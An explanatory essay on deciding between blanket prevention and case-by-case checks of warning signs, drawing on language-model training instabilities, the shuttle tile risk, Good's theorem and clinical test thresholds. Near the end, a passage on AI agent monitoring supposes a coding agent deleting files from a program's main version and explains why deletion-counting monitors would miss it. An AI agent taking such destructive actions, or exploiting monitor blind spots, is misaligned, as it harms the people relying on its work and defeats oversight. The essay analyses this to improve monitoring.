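# When to forbid approaching a warning sign and when to check each case

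## Warning signs, failures and two ways to decide

Some failures cannot be predicted individually but tend to follow a condition that people can observe beforehand. Engineers call this condition a precursor, or warning sign. It makes failure more likely but does not show which instance will fail. People can respond with one of two broad policies: a blanket rule, which forbids approaching the sign in every case, or a check, which examines each case to decide whether to proceed.

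### A training run with growing logits

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps that together make up a training run. At each step the software measures the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions of the next piece of text get worse. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. The learning rate scales that move. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can do a rollback, resuming from an earlier checkpoint and discarding the steps since. They may do this after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may recover or may ruin the run, or after divergence, where the loss climbs and does not come back down.

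Logits are raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that the model converts into positive shares summing to one, using the softmax formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Output logits score the candidates for the next word, and attention logits score how much weight one position in the text should give to another. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, write attention logits as $z_{ij} = \langle q_i, k_j \rangle / \sqrt{d}$, the dot product of a query vector for one position and a key vector for the other, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. If one attention logit far exceeds the others, softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single position, and training can fail.

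*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a mid-sized run, with a model of 53 billion parameters, in which the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The report says that logits of that size usually bring instability, including large loss spikes and "occasional divergence". This was a clear warning sign, but it didn't establish whether the run would fail. Engineers who see such a curve can decide never to let logits grow like this in any run. Or they can inspect each episode (which parts of the model are affected, whether the gradient is growing too, whether the loss is still falling) and intervene only if something looks wrong.

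The Kimi Team capped attention logits when training its full-sized model, which has about a trillion parameters. After every step, its QK-Clip procedure checks the largest logit in each attention head, one of the parallel units that each compute their own attention. If that logit exceeds 100, the procedure shrinks the weights that produce it. In a standard attention head with a largest logit of 400, it would halve both the query and the key weights, which brings the logit back to 100. During the run, the largest logits rose to the cap, stayed there, and settled lower after roughly 30% of the steps. The loss showed no spike over 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One smooth run is weak evidence of how many spikes the cap prevented, since the model might have trained smoothly without it.

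Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, started with the other policy, checking each loss spike in its 32-billion-parameter run. The team treated a spike as fine if the model recovered quickly and its trajectory did not change. The run later became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps, and the team fixed this by changing the architecture so that queries and keys are always normalised, according to Marin's *32B Retrospective*.

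### Rates, costs and the meaning of "unpredictable"

A check is an attempt to tell the instances that will fail from those that will not. Detecting that the sign is present is not enough. QK-Clip measures the largest logit at every step, but it rescales every head whose largest logit exceeds 100 without estimating whether that head's growth would do harm.

A check's sensitivity is the share of would-be failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless instances that it flags. Neither means much without the base rate, which is the share of instances showing the sign that would fail if nobody intervened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 episodes of logit growth would end in divergence. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 harmless episodes, so most of its alarms would be false. Of the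 74 episodes it cleared, 2 would still fail. A blanket rule would avoid all 10 failures but give up all 90 harmless episodes.

Which policy is better depends on how bad the outcomes are. A policy's expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of wasting 1,000 hours of computing has an expected loss of 100 hours. The value of information of a check is how much it lowers expected loss compared with the best decision made without it. A check that would never change the decision has zero value, however accurate it is.

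Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, studied a case of this kind before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. As she recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004), she and a student used records of the shuttle's first 33 flights to analyse the tiles that shielded it from heat on re-entry. Technicians had found a few tiles that were very poorly bonded to the hull. Debris or even ordinary vibration might dislodge one, the gap could expose its neighbours, and hot gas could then burn through the aluminium skin. Paté-Cornell and her student estimated the risk of losing the vehicle and crew because of tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

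That figure illustrates what "unpredictable" means throughout this subject. Paté-Cornell could estimate the risk for the class of flights but could not identify which flight would fail. In a smaller example, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, injected a numerical error into small language models at a strength near the threshold for harm. They repeated the training run with four random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and two of the four runs collapsed. The experimenters knew the setting was dangerous, but only roughly how dangerous, because four runs give a very imprecise estimate of the rate. They could not have predicted from the setting alone which two runs would collapse.

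Unpredictability in this sense depends on what someone has measured, and more measurement can reduce it. Paté-Cornell found that about 15% of the tiles carried 85% of the risk, which gave inspectors a much smaller class of tiles to worry about. Wortsman and colleagues used the growth of attention logits in small models to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a particular learning rate, then trained it and confirmed the prediction. Their study covers slow divergence, not sudden spikes. People also often know that a warning sign has a tipping point, a level beyond which failure occurs or becomes more likely, without a good idea of where it is.

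### What a prohibition can name

"Never let this happen" can refer to the failure, the warning sign, or approaching the sign, and these three prohibitions work differently.

| The prohibition names | In a training run | In shuttle maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the failure | The loss must not diverge | No burn-through on re-entry |
| the sign | No attention logit above 100 | No flight with a weakly bonded tile |
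| the approach | Normalise queries and keys from the first step | No shortcuts in curing the glue |

Nobody can directly obey a ban on the failure. The ban sets a goal but leaves open whether people should pursue that goal with rules or by checking each case.

Banning the sign gives people something to act on, but it lets them operate right at the boundary, as the Kimi run did for the first third of its length. The ban also depends on the boundary being in the right place. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the largest attention logit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished, working model, is about 4,800. Between 26 and 28 of the model's heads exceed 100 by design, and a cap copied from Kimi K2 would have rescaled all of them.

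A blanket rule, as the term is used here, bans the approach itself, so it acts earlier still. For the shuttle, the approach began in the workshop. Paté-Cornell learned that tile technicians were under heavy time pressure and that at least one was spitting into the glue to make it cure faster, which may have weakened the bond later. In training, a blanket rule usually takes the form of standing prevention, a change made to the recipe in advance that keeps the run out of the dangerous condition. For example, query-key normalisation (QK-norm) rescales the query and key vectors to a standard size before the model multiplies them, so growth in the underlying weights no longer directly increases the logits.

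Such a rule adds overhead to every run, including those that would have gone well. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) reports about 10% faster training with an alternative that drops the extra normalisation, although it tested one architecture for only 5,000 steps. The rule also has to block every way the warning sign can arise. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for making predictions from tables, reports that the factors multiplying the attention logits kept growing even with QK-norm, through adjustable gains that the normalisation had left in place. The developers then removed the gains and added a penalty on the one remaining coefficient.

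### Signs that cause the failure and signs that accompany it

Forbidding a warning sign, or forbidding anyone to approach it, prevents failures only if the sign is part of what leads to the failure. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but holding the needle still does not stop the storm. If something else causes both the sign and the failure, a rule that suppresses the sign imposes a restriction with no benefit, and may do harm by removing the warning.

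Growing output logits show how hard it is to tell a warning sign from a failure. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax shares unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. In exact arithmetic, it is therefore harmless for all the logits to drift up or down by the same amount. But computers round, and BF16, the format common in training, rounds large numbers coarsely. Near 1 it can distinguish values less than a hundredth apart, but between 512 and 1,024 its steps are 4 wide, so small differences between large logits disappear.

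Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, separated the effect of logit drift from that of rounding. They trained small models for far longer than usual and varied only the precision of the final layer, which produces the output logits. The logits grew at every precision. The runs with the coarsest arithmetic diverged first, those with standard mixed precision diverged later, and those that used FP32 for the final layer stayed stable across five seeds. Logit growth therefore helps cause divergence at lower precision but can accompany healthy training in FP32, where a rule against it would have prevented no failures. The models were tiny by current standards (28 million parameters) and the learning rates deliberately high, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding may not fully apply to larger models trained normally.

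Observing more runs would not have settled the matter, since the sign and the failure can occur together for either reason. Settling it requires changing the suspected cause while holding the rest fixed. Xie and colleagues did this for a different sign, the largest factor by which the query weights can stretch an input, which climbed steeply before their models collapsed. At each step they removed the part of the update that lay along the directions the query and key weights already stretched most, then scaled the remainder back up to the update's original size. In all four runs the stretch factor stayed between 11 and 16, and none collapsed within 15,900 steps. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, the factor reached between 237 and 491, and two of the four runs collapsed. These results support the causal reading of the climb.

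Even so, the stretch factor matters mainly because it inflates the logits. When QK-norm stopped it from doing so, training stayed stable even though the stretch factor reached values at which runs without QK-norm fail.

People can still use an accompanying sign to decide when to check a case, even if it doesn't justify a prohibition.

### Four conditions that can favour a blanket rule

Checking each case has the advantage of letting people go ahead in the harmless ones, which a blanket rule forbids. The rule can still be better if the check provides little information, takes too many resources, or is itself dangerous, or if the person doing it misuses it.

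A check gives little information when its results are similar for failing and harmless cases. Xie and colleagues rejected the stretch factor as an alarm because its values in healthy runs overlapped with those in runs that later failed. Technicians tested the shuttle's tile bonds with a pull of 10 pounds per square inch, but poorly bonded tiles could pass.

Even a good check may take too much money or computation to use. Paté-Cornell writes that ultrasound might have found the weak bonds, at considerable expense. In large training runs, the standard fast software for attention, FlashAttention, never stores the full table of logits, so finding the largest one requires either rewriting the software or computing the logits a second time. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call both unacceptable at scale in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*. That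 seems too strong as a general claim, because the Kimi Team did collect the largest logits throughout a very large run, and Xie and colleagues, with far smaller models, read theirs from four fixed text samples every 50 to 200 steps. The computation a check needs depends heavily on how often it runs and on how much data.

A check is dangerous when gathering the evidence means going closer to the failure. Letting an unstable training run continue to see whether it recovers is one such check, because waiting can make the remedy ineffective. Xie and colleagues rolled back to two checkpoints saved after the trouble had begun, reshuffled the data and reset the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes), but both runs collapsed again.

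The shuttle is an example of misuse that need not have involved bad faith. NASA apparently thought Paté-Cornell's estimate of the tile risk was too high, because many flights had passed without a lost tile, and asked a contractor to redo it. Paté-Cornell had counted weakly bonded tiles. The contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight, and there had been only one in 68 flights, so the computed risk fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about its original level. This is Paté-Cornell's account of a dispute over her own figure, but she is right that one lost tile was far too little data to support a lower number, and that the people who wanted to keep flying had chosen what to count.

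## When a check is worth its cost

Whether to avoid a case, check it or go ahead depends on six quantities. Let $p$ be the base rate of failure among cases that show the warning sign, and $L$ the loss from a failure. Let $B$ be the cost of avoiding a case, which covers both the overhead of avoidance and whatever the case would have yielded had it gone well. A check has cost $k$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$.

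In the simplest model, avoidance always prevents the failure, $L$ is larger than $B$, and the check itself does no harm. People in this model go ahead after a clean result, avoid the case after an alarm, and care only about expected cost.

### Three policies and their expected costs

Always going ahead costs $pL$ per case on average, and always avoiding costs $B$. Checking can end in four ways.

| | Alarm, so avoid | Clean result, so go ahead |
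| --- | --- | --- |
| Case would fail | probability $ps$, cost $B$ | probability $p(1-s)$, cost $L$ |
| Case is harmless | probability $(1-p)f$, cost $B$ | probability $(1-p)(1-f)$, cost 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the price of the check gives the expected cost of checking:

$$k + psB + p(1-s)L + (1-p)fB$$

The four probabilities sum to one, so the cost of avoidance, $B$, splits into the same four parts: $psB + p(1-s)B + (1-p)fB + (1-p)(1-f)B$. Two of these parts also appear in the cost of checking and cancel in the comparison. Avoidance is therefore cheaper than checking when

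$$k + p(1-s)(L-B) > (1-p)(1-f)B$$

The left side is the price of the check plus the extra loss from the failures it misses. The right side is what checking saves by letting harmless cases go ahead. The same kind of subtraction shows that checking is cheaper than always going ahead when

$$ps(L-B) > k + (1-p)fB$$

Here the check earns its keep by catching failures, and has to cover its own price and the cost of its false alarms.

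Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of cases would fail, avoidance takes one day of work, a check takes a little under half an hour ($k = 0.05$ working days), and 20% of harmless cases set off an alarm. The table gives the expected time spent or lost per case, in days, for three sizes of loss.

| Loss $L$ | Always go ahead | Always avoid | Check, $s = 0.9$ | Check, $s = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
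| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.304 | 0.456 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.464 | 1.256 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 2.264 | 10.256 |

When a failure means losing 100 days, a check that catches 90% of failures loses less than half as much time on average as avoidance. A check that catches half of them loses more time than avoidance, and the break-even point is a check that catches about 63%. When a failure means losing 1,000 days, the break-even point rises to about 96%, so even the 90% check loses more time than avoidance. That check still loses far less time than going ahead without one, but the relevant comparison is with avoidance when avoidance is available.

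### Why a larger loss favours avoidance

A check becomes more valuable as the stakes rise only while going ahead is the default. Once $L$ exceeds $B/p$ (50 days in the example), someone with no further information should avoid the sign, so a check can help only by letting harmless cases go ahead. A perfect check that took no time would let all of them go ahead and save $(1-p)B$, or 0.98 days per case. This maximum does not depend on $L$, whereas the expected loss from the check's misses, $p(1-s)(L-B)$, grows with $L$ without limit.

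Rearranging the avoidance condition gives the largest share of failures that a check can miss and still break even:

$$1 - s = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)B - k}{p(L-B)}$$

In the example, this share falls from 37% to 3.7% when the loss rises tenfold. If $k$ exceeds $(1-p)(1-f)B$, which is 0.784 days here, checking is worse than avoidance even if the check never misses a failure.

A required sensitivity of 0.96 is also hard to verify. If 2% of cases fail, 1,000 cases would include about 20 failures. A check that caught all 20 could still miss up to 14% of failures in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses less than 3.7% would take about 80 failures without a miss, or about 4,000 cases. Few people who face a very damaging failure have that many failures on record.

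Checking is also rarely worthwhile when a failure would lose little time compared with avoidance. With the numbers above, the check with a sensitivity of 0.9 is the policy that loses the least time on average when a failure would lose between about 15 and 368 days. For the check with a sensitivity of 0.5, the range is only about 26 to 74 days. It is better to go ahead and accept the occasional failure below those ranges, and to avoid every case above them.

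### Free information and Good's theorem

When the loss is 100 days, using the check with a sensitivity of 0.5 leaves people 0.256 days worse off than avoiding every case. Running the check accounts for only 0.05 days of that, so they would still be 0.206 days worse off if it took no time. It seems odd that having more information could do harm.

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before choosing an act never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses the observation correctly. Expected utility measures how good outcomes are for that person, and the theorem assumes that they choose the act that maximises it. Observing first raises expected utility unless a single act is best whatever the observation turns out to be. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence to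 one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note.

The proof rests on one inequality. Let $f(j,k)$ be the contribution to expected utility from choosing act $j$ when the observation has result $k$. Then

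$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \ge \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each result, which gives the left side, while someone who doesn't observe has to pick one act for all results, which gives the right side. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government choosing tax regimes. If the government picks the best regime for each state, national income must be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime, because no state does worse.

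Because the numbers are costs instead of utilities, the person looks for the smallest one. The next table splits the expected costs of the two checks by result, assuming that the loss is 100 days and the checks are free. Each entry is the probability of the result multiplied by the expected cost of the act that follows.

| Check and act | After a clean result | After an alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
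| $s = 0.9$, go ahead | 0.200 | 1.800 | 2 |
| $s = 0.9$, avoid | 0.786 | 0.214 | 1 |
| $s = 0.5$, go ahead | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| $s = 0.5$, avoid | 0.794 | 0.206 | 1 |

With the better check, going ahead after a clean result and avoiding after an alarm gives the lowest expected loss, 0.414 days. The best decision without the check has an expected loss of 1 day, so the value of information is 0.586 days, or 0.536 after subtracting the 0.05 days for the check itself. With the worse check, avoiding gives the lowest expected loss after either result, so the value of information is zero.

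The damage came from acting on a clean result that should not have changed the decision. After a clean result from the worse check, the probability of failure is still 1.26%. Since a failure loses 100 days, going ahead loses 1.26 days on average, which is more than the one day lost by avoiding the case. Someone who understood this would avoid the case anyway and waste only the time spent on the check.

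A check that is free, harmless and correctly used is at worst useless. So for anyone who minimises expected cost, a check's poor quality alone doesn't justify forbidding it. A blanket rule that also forbids checking must be justified by the cost of the check, the danger of carrying it out, or the likelihood that people will misuse the result. Low sensitivity, whatever its cause, can justify such a rule only because the check isn't worth its cost or because people will trust it too much.

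Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, apply the same reasoning to an owner deciding whether to repair a structure that might collapse, and whether to inspect it first. For a risk-neutral owner, the value of information is the highest price worth paying for the inspection. The value of perfect information, which would reveal the structure's true state, sets an upper limit on what any inspection could be worth. The owner can therefore reject an inspection that costs more than this limit without working out how accurate it is.

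### When free information can do harm

Good's proof is valid, so any exception must be a case where one of its premises fails. One premise is that the observation is free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, and they also stress that the observation must not affect whether the available acts succeed. Pulling on a shuttle tile hard enough to loosen it would break that condition.

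The proof also needs the person to be certain of updating correctly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows what happens without that certainty. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can make a small bet, which wins or loses \$1, or a reckless one, which wins \$2 or loses \$10, or she can decline to bet. If she sees the first toss, she should raise her probability that the second will land the same way to two thirds. The small bet is then worth a third of a dollar on average, so the first toss is useful evidence. But Ann suspects that she might overreact, become very confident and make the reckless bet, which by her present judgement loses \$2 on average. If she puts the chance of overreacting above one in seven, she should refuse to look. (Neth sets her overconfidence at exactly 90%, where the two bets happen to tie, but anything slightly higher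 makes the example work.)

This holds even if Ann would not overreact, as long as she thinks it likely enough that she will. The same reasoning applies to someone who expects to treat a clean check as proof of safety. In both cases, choosing to remain ignorant is sensible and consistent with maximizing expected utility. Neth also notes that the theorem does not cover a person deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing, a point Good made in 1974. This matters because those who write safety rules are often not those who will read the results of the check.

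Some exceptions come from preferences that depart from expected utility. A person with risk-weighted preferences gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Suppose the better check from the table takes no time, and this person treats a 0.2% chance of a bad outcome as 0.9%, a 0.25% chance as 0.99%, and a 21.6% chance as 25%. After a clean result, she would face a 0.25% chance of losing 100 days. She would weigh this as a loss of 0.99 days and go ahead, since avoidance loses a full day. Before checking, though, a plan to check and follow the result has a 0.2% chance of losing 100 days and a 21.6% chance of losing at least one. She would weigh this as a loss of $99 \times 0.009 + 0.25 = 1.14$ days, which is worse than avoidance. She would therefore rather not check, because after a clean result she would take a gamble that she doesn't currently want.

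Something similar can happen to people who describe their uncertainty with a range of probabilities, including those who are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they dislike acting on unknown odds. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to such people under the plausible decision theories. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the preferences or against the theorem's advice. Someone who defends a blanket rule on these grounds should say so, because the defence depends on contested preferences and would not persuade a person who only wants to minimise expected losses.

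Ahmed and Salow offer a stranger exception, in which the observation is inexact. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A person who looks at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the remaining possibilities are 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd". At even positions the evidence favours "odd", so someone who looked and then bet on odd or even would always bet wrongly. The example requires that the viewer can't tell exactly what evidence the glance provided, an idea that epistemologists dispute. It has little force against a check that produces a written number, with a fixed instruction for each number.

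Other people's reactions to the result are a more practical worry. Pozzi and colleagues study owners who must repair a structure whenever its estimated probability of failure passes a legal limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repair costs an owner 30, collapse costs her 100, and the law requires repair above a 15% probability of collapse. She now estimates the probability at 10%, so her expected cost is 10. An inspection is equally likely to change the estimate to 0% or 20%. At 20% she would rather accept an expected cost of 20 than pay 30 for repair, but the law would require the repair. Her expected cost with an inspection is therefore half of 30, or 15, and she would pay up to 5 to avoid it.

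Her refusal is rational for her but may be bad for others, since the limit presumably exists because a collapse would harm more people than the owner. Pozzi and colleagues find that such limits can also make people overvalue information, because an almost worthless measurement might move an estimate just across the limit. A prohibition that takes effect only once someone has found a high risk can discourage people from looking for it. A blanket rule triggered by an easily visible sign reduces this problem, because the owner can't avoid the rule by declining to look.

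### Test and treatment thresholds

Doctors face the same three options when a patient may have a disease: withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probabilities of disease at which the best option changes. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher test-treatment threshold, and test if it is between the two.

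Treatment corresponds to avoidance here, and the disease to a case that would fail. Solving the two conditions for $p$ gives the thresholds in the notation used above:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{fB + k}{fB + s(L-B)} \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-f)B - k}{(1-f)B + (1-s)(L-B)}$$

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas in which $k$ includes the test's price and any harm it does to the patient. This is a simple way to include danger in the model, at least when the harm doesn't depend on the patient's condition.

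For a loss of 100 days, the check with a sensitivity of 0.9 is worth using when the probability of failure is between 0.28% and 7.0%. The check with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worth using only between 0.50% and 1.5%. The example's 2% is inside the first range but just above the second, so only the more sensitive check beat avoidance. If the loss rises to 1,000 days, the more sensitive check's range falls to 0.03% to 0.74%.

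These ranges imply, perhaps counterintuitively, that when a warning sign has a higher base rate of failure, that can be a reason to stop checking. A doctor who is nearly sure that a patient has a dangerous infection doesn't wait for a mediocre test, because a negative result would not be enough to justify withholding treatment.

If the check costs nothing, the width of the range depends only on how much the results shift the odds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* measures this shift with likelihood ratios, which compare how often a result occurs in patients with and without the disease. An alarm from the better check is 4.5 times as common in failing cases as in harmless ones, and a clean result is one eighth as common. Dividing the break-even odds of 1 to 99 by 4.5 and by one eighth gives a range of 0.22% to 7.5%. Including the check's cost narrows the range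 slightly, to the 0.28% to 7.0% given above.

The classic threshold model holds costs fixed while the probability varies. *The threshold model revisited* also considers costs and probabilities that depend on each other. In training runs, for example, episodes that are more likely to fail might also waste more computing when they fail. A single value of $L$ would then understate the case for avoiding the episodes that look most likely to fail.

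### When nobody agrees on the size of the loss

The thresholds require a figure for $L$, and people often disagree about it. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, works through a range of possible answers. It starts from the probability $p_t$ at which a person would be indifferent between acting and not acting. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The method then scores a test by its net benefit:

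$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \cdot \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients. In the model above, $p_t$ is $B/L$, and multiplying the net benefit by $L - B$ gives the expected saving over always going ahead, before the price of the check. For a loss of 100 days, the net benefit is 0.0160 for the better check, 0.0101 for avoiding every case and 0.0080 for the worse check. The ranking is the same as before.

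*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses this method to judge software that screens for opioid misuse. The software adds value at a given threshold only if its net benefit exceeds that of both treating everyone and treating no one. Engineers evaluating a monitor for training runs could use the same standard. They should compare the monitor with having no monitor, as many probably would anyway, and also with preventing the dangerous condition in every run.

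The curve shows how closely people must agree on how bad a failure is before they can agree to use a check. If both checks were free, each would be useful to anyone whose threshold for avoiding a case fell between the probability of failure after a clean result and the probability after an alarm. That range is 1.26% to 4.9% for the worse check and 0.25% to 8.4% for the better one. Outside that range, a check can't change a sensible decision. People who think a failure is anywhere from 12 to 390 times as bad as avoiding a case could therefore all agree to use the better check, without settling whose estimate is right.

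### Where to set the alarm

So far, $s$ and $f$ have been fixed, but people can often adjust them. Lowering the level at which a monitor raises an alarm catches more failures and also flags more harmless cases. The best setting is the one at which a further small change in either direction would no longer reduce expected cost. At that point,

$$p(L-B)\,\Delta s = (1-p)B\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ are the small increases in sensitivity and false alarms from lowering the level a little. At a loss of 100 days, catching one more percentage point of failures justifies about 2 more points of false alarms. At 1,000 days, it justifies about 20.

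Lowering the alarm level can reverse the earlier result. At a loss of 1,000 days, the better check had an expected cost of 2.264 and did worse than avoidance. If a lower alarm level raised its sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 60%, its expected cost would fall to 0.858, below that of avoidance. So people should see whether they can make a check more sensitive before rejecting it because the stakes are high. If the loss keeps growing, the best alarm level may keep falling until the check flags nearly everything. Avoiding every case would then give almost the same result without the inspection.

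Paté-Cornell has studied this choice of level since the 1980s, and her model includes factors that the simple one leaves out. In her example, if a smoke alarm is too sensitive, people switch it off, and if it is not sensitive enough, the fire grows too large before anyone acts. Her model therefore includes how the danger develops over time, how much people still respond given the alarm's record of true and false alerts, and how well they use the lead time between the warning and the failure.

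Lead time also affects how long to keep gathering evidence. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model an intelligence analyst who can warn a decision-maker now or wait for more signals, and apply the model to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. They argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread. Even when each possible attack was unlikely, the consequences could make a warning worthwhile. Waiting for a clearer signal may raise $s$, but an alarm that arrives too late for anyone to respond should not count towards $s$.

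*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, calculates how the best threshold for warning changes when false alarms make people less likely to respond. In its version of the fable, running to help costs the villagers \$60 of labour, and a wolf would eat \$600 worth of sheep. If the villagers always responded, the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf exceeded 10%, and up to 90% of his warnings might be false. If people respond less when false alarms are common, the best threshold is higher. Roulston and Smith first assume that the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, and that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When responding costs very little, the best threshold is then about 58%, whereas it would be close to zero if everyone always responded.

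That assumption about how people respond is extreme. If the public is more tolerant of false alarms and responding costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts expected costs by more than half. For rare events and very intolerant users, the saving falls below 5%, because people ignore nearly every warning whatever the threshold. These figures come from assumed response curves, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that how thresholds affect real responses is poorly understood.

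In their model, unless people are perfectly compliant, they don't respond at all to a warning issued in every case. A rule to avoid every case showing a sign, when 98% of those cases are harmless, is close to such a warning. If people can ignore the rule case by case, they may learn to do so, and the calculated cost of "always avoid" will no longer be accurate. The problem is smaller when avoidance is built into the equipment or the training recipe, because the rule then works even if people don't believe each warning.

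## Why checks can fail near a warning sign

A better instrument, unlike a lower alarm level, can catch more failures without flagging more harmless cases. Someone with a poor check might therefore try to improve it before deciding to avoid every case. How much that helps depends on why the failures are hard to predict.

Sometimes the outcome depends on a variable that nobody measures, such as the strength of the glue under a shuttle tile. Measuring it can make a poor check good. In other cases people measure the right things, but the outcome is so sensitive to them that a tiny error changes the prediction, and extra precision may help very little. The outcome can also depend on random shocks that haven't happened yet, so a measurement taken today can at best show how likely failure is.

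A single failure can involve more than one of these. The four runs by Xie and colleagues, two of which collapsed, differed only in their random seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed and exactly the same order of arithmetic gives the same result, so the seed is a hidden variable. But knowing the seed isn't enough to predict the outcome in practice, because small differences in the starting weights or the order of the data can grow until they decide it. The only sure way to find out is to train the model with that seed, which takes as much computing as the run the check is meant to protect.

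### Hidden variables

Repeating a check won't help if it misses failures because it measures the wrong thing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, analyses a group of automated monitors that take noisy readings of an AI agent, a system that acts by itself, for instance by placing trades or changing code. Suppose a coding agent that has been deleting files from a scratch copy of a program starts deleting them from the main version at the same rate. Monitors that count deletions would not detect the change, however many there were and however often they took readings, but a single monitor that checked which files were being deleted would.

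Extra monitors also help less when they share errors. If each monitor's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $N$ readings has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and averaging even a thousand leaves it just above 50%. Monitors that all read the same log have correlated errors because a mistake in the log affects all of them.

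A safeguard that keeps pushing a risky quantity back down can hide how strong the upward pressure is. Nagaraj and Lee therefore prefer monitors that track what the agent attempts, before any correction. Similarly, while the cap on attention logits in the Kimi K2 run holds the largest logit at 100, that logit gives little information about how fast the underlying weights would grow without the cap. Engineers could still record how often the cap acts and how much it shrinks the weights.

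### Sensitive dependence on starting conditions

Some systems have two or more possible final states, and the starting point determines which one they reach. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to one final state from those that lead to another. If people can measure the starting point only to within an error $\varepsilon$, they can predict the outcome unless the starting point is within about $\varepsilon$ of that boundary. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems of this kind commonly need very accurate starting conditions for a reliable prediction. The share of starting points with an uncertain outcome follows a power law:

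$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{a}, \qquad a = N - D$$

Here $N$ is the dimension of the space of starting points and $D$ is the dimension of the boundary. In a plane, $N = 2$ and a smooth curve has $D = 1$, so $a = 1$ and halving the error halves the uncertain share. A fractal boundary, which has new wiggles at every magnification, can have any dimension between 1 and 2.

The formula comes from counting squares. Covering a boundary of dimension $D$ with squares of side $\varepsilon$ takes a number of squares proportional to $\varepsilon^{-D}$. Each square has area $\varepsilon^2$, so the region they cover, where the outcome is uncertain, has an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-D}$.

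To halve the uncertain share, people must reduce the error by a factor of $2^{1/a}$. The next table gives this factor for a smooth curve and for three fractal dimensions that come up in training neural networks.

| Dimension of the boundary | Exponent $a$ | Precision needed to halve the uncertain share | Uncertain share left after ten times the precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 10% of the original |
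| 1.17 | 0.83 | 2.3 times | 15% |
| 1.55 | 0.45 | 4.7 times | 35% |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | $2^{50}$ times | 95% |

Very small exponents also occur outside machine learning. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports that, in a mathematical model of connected nerve cells, cutting uncertainty tenfold would take about 400,000 ($10^{5.6}$) times the precision.

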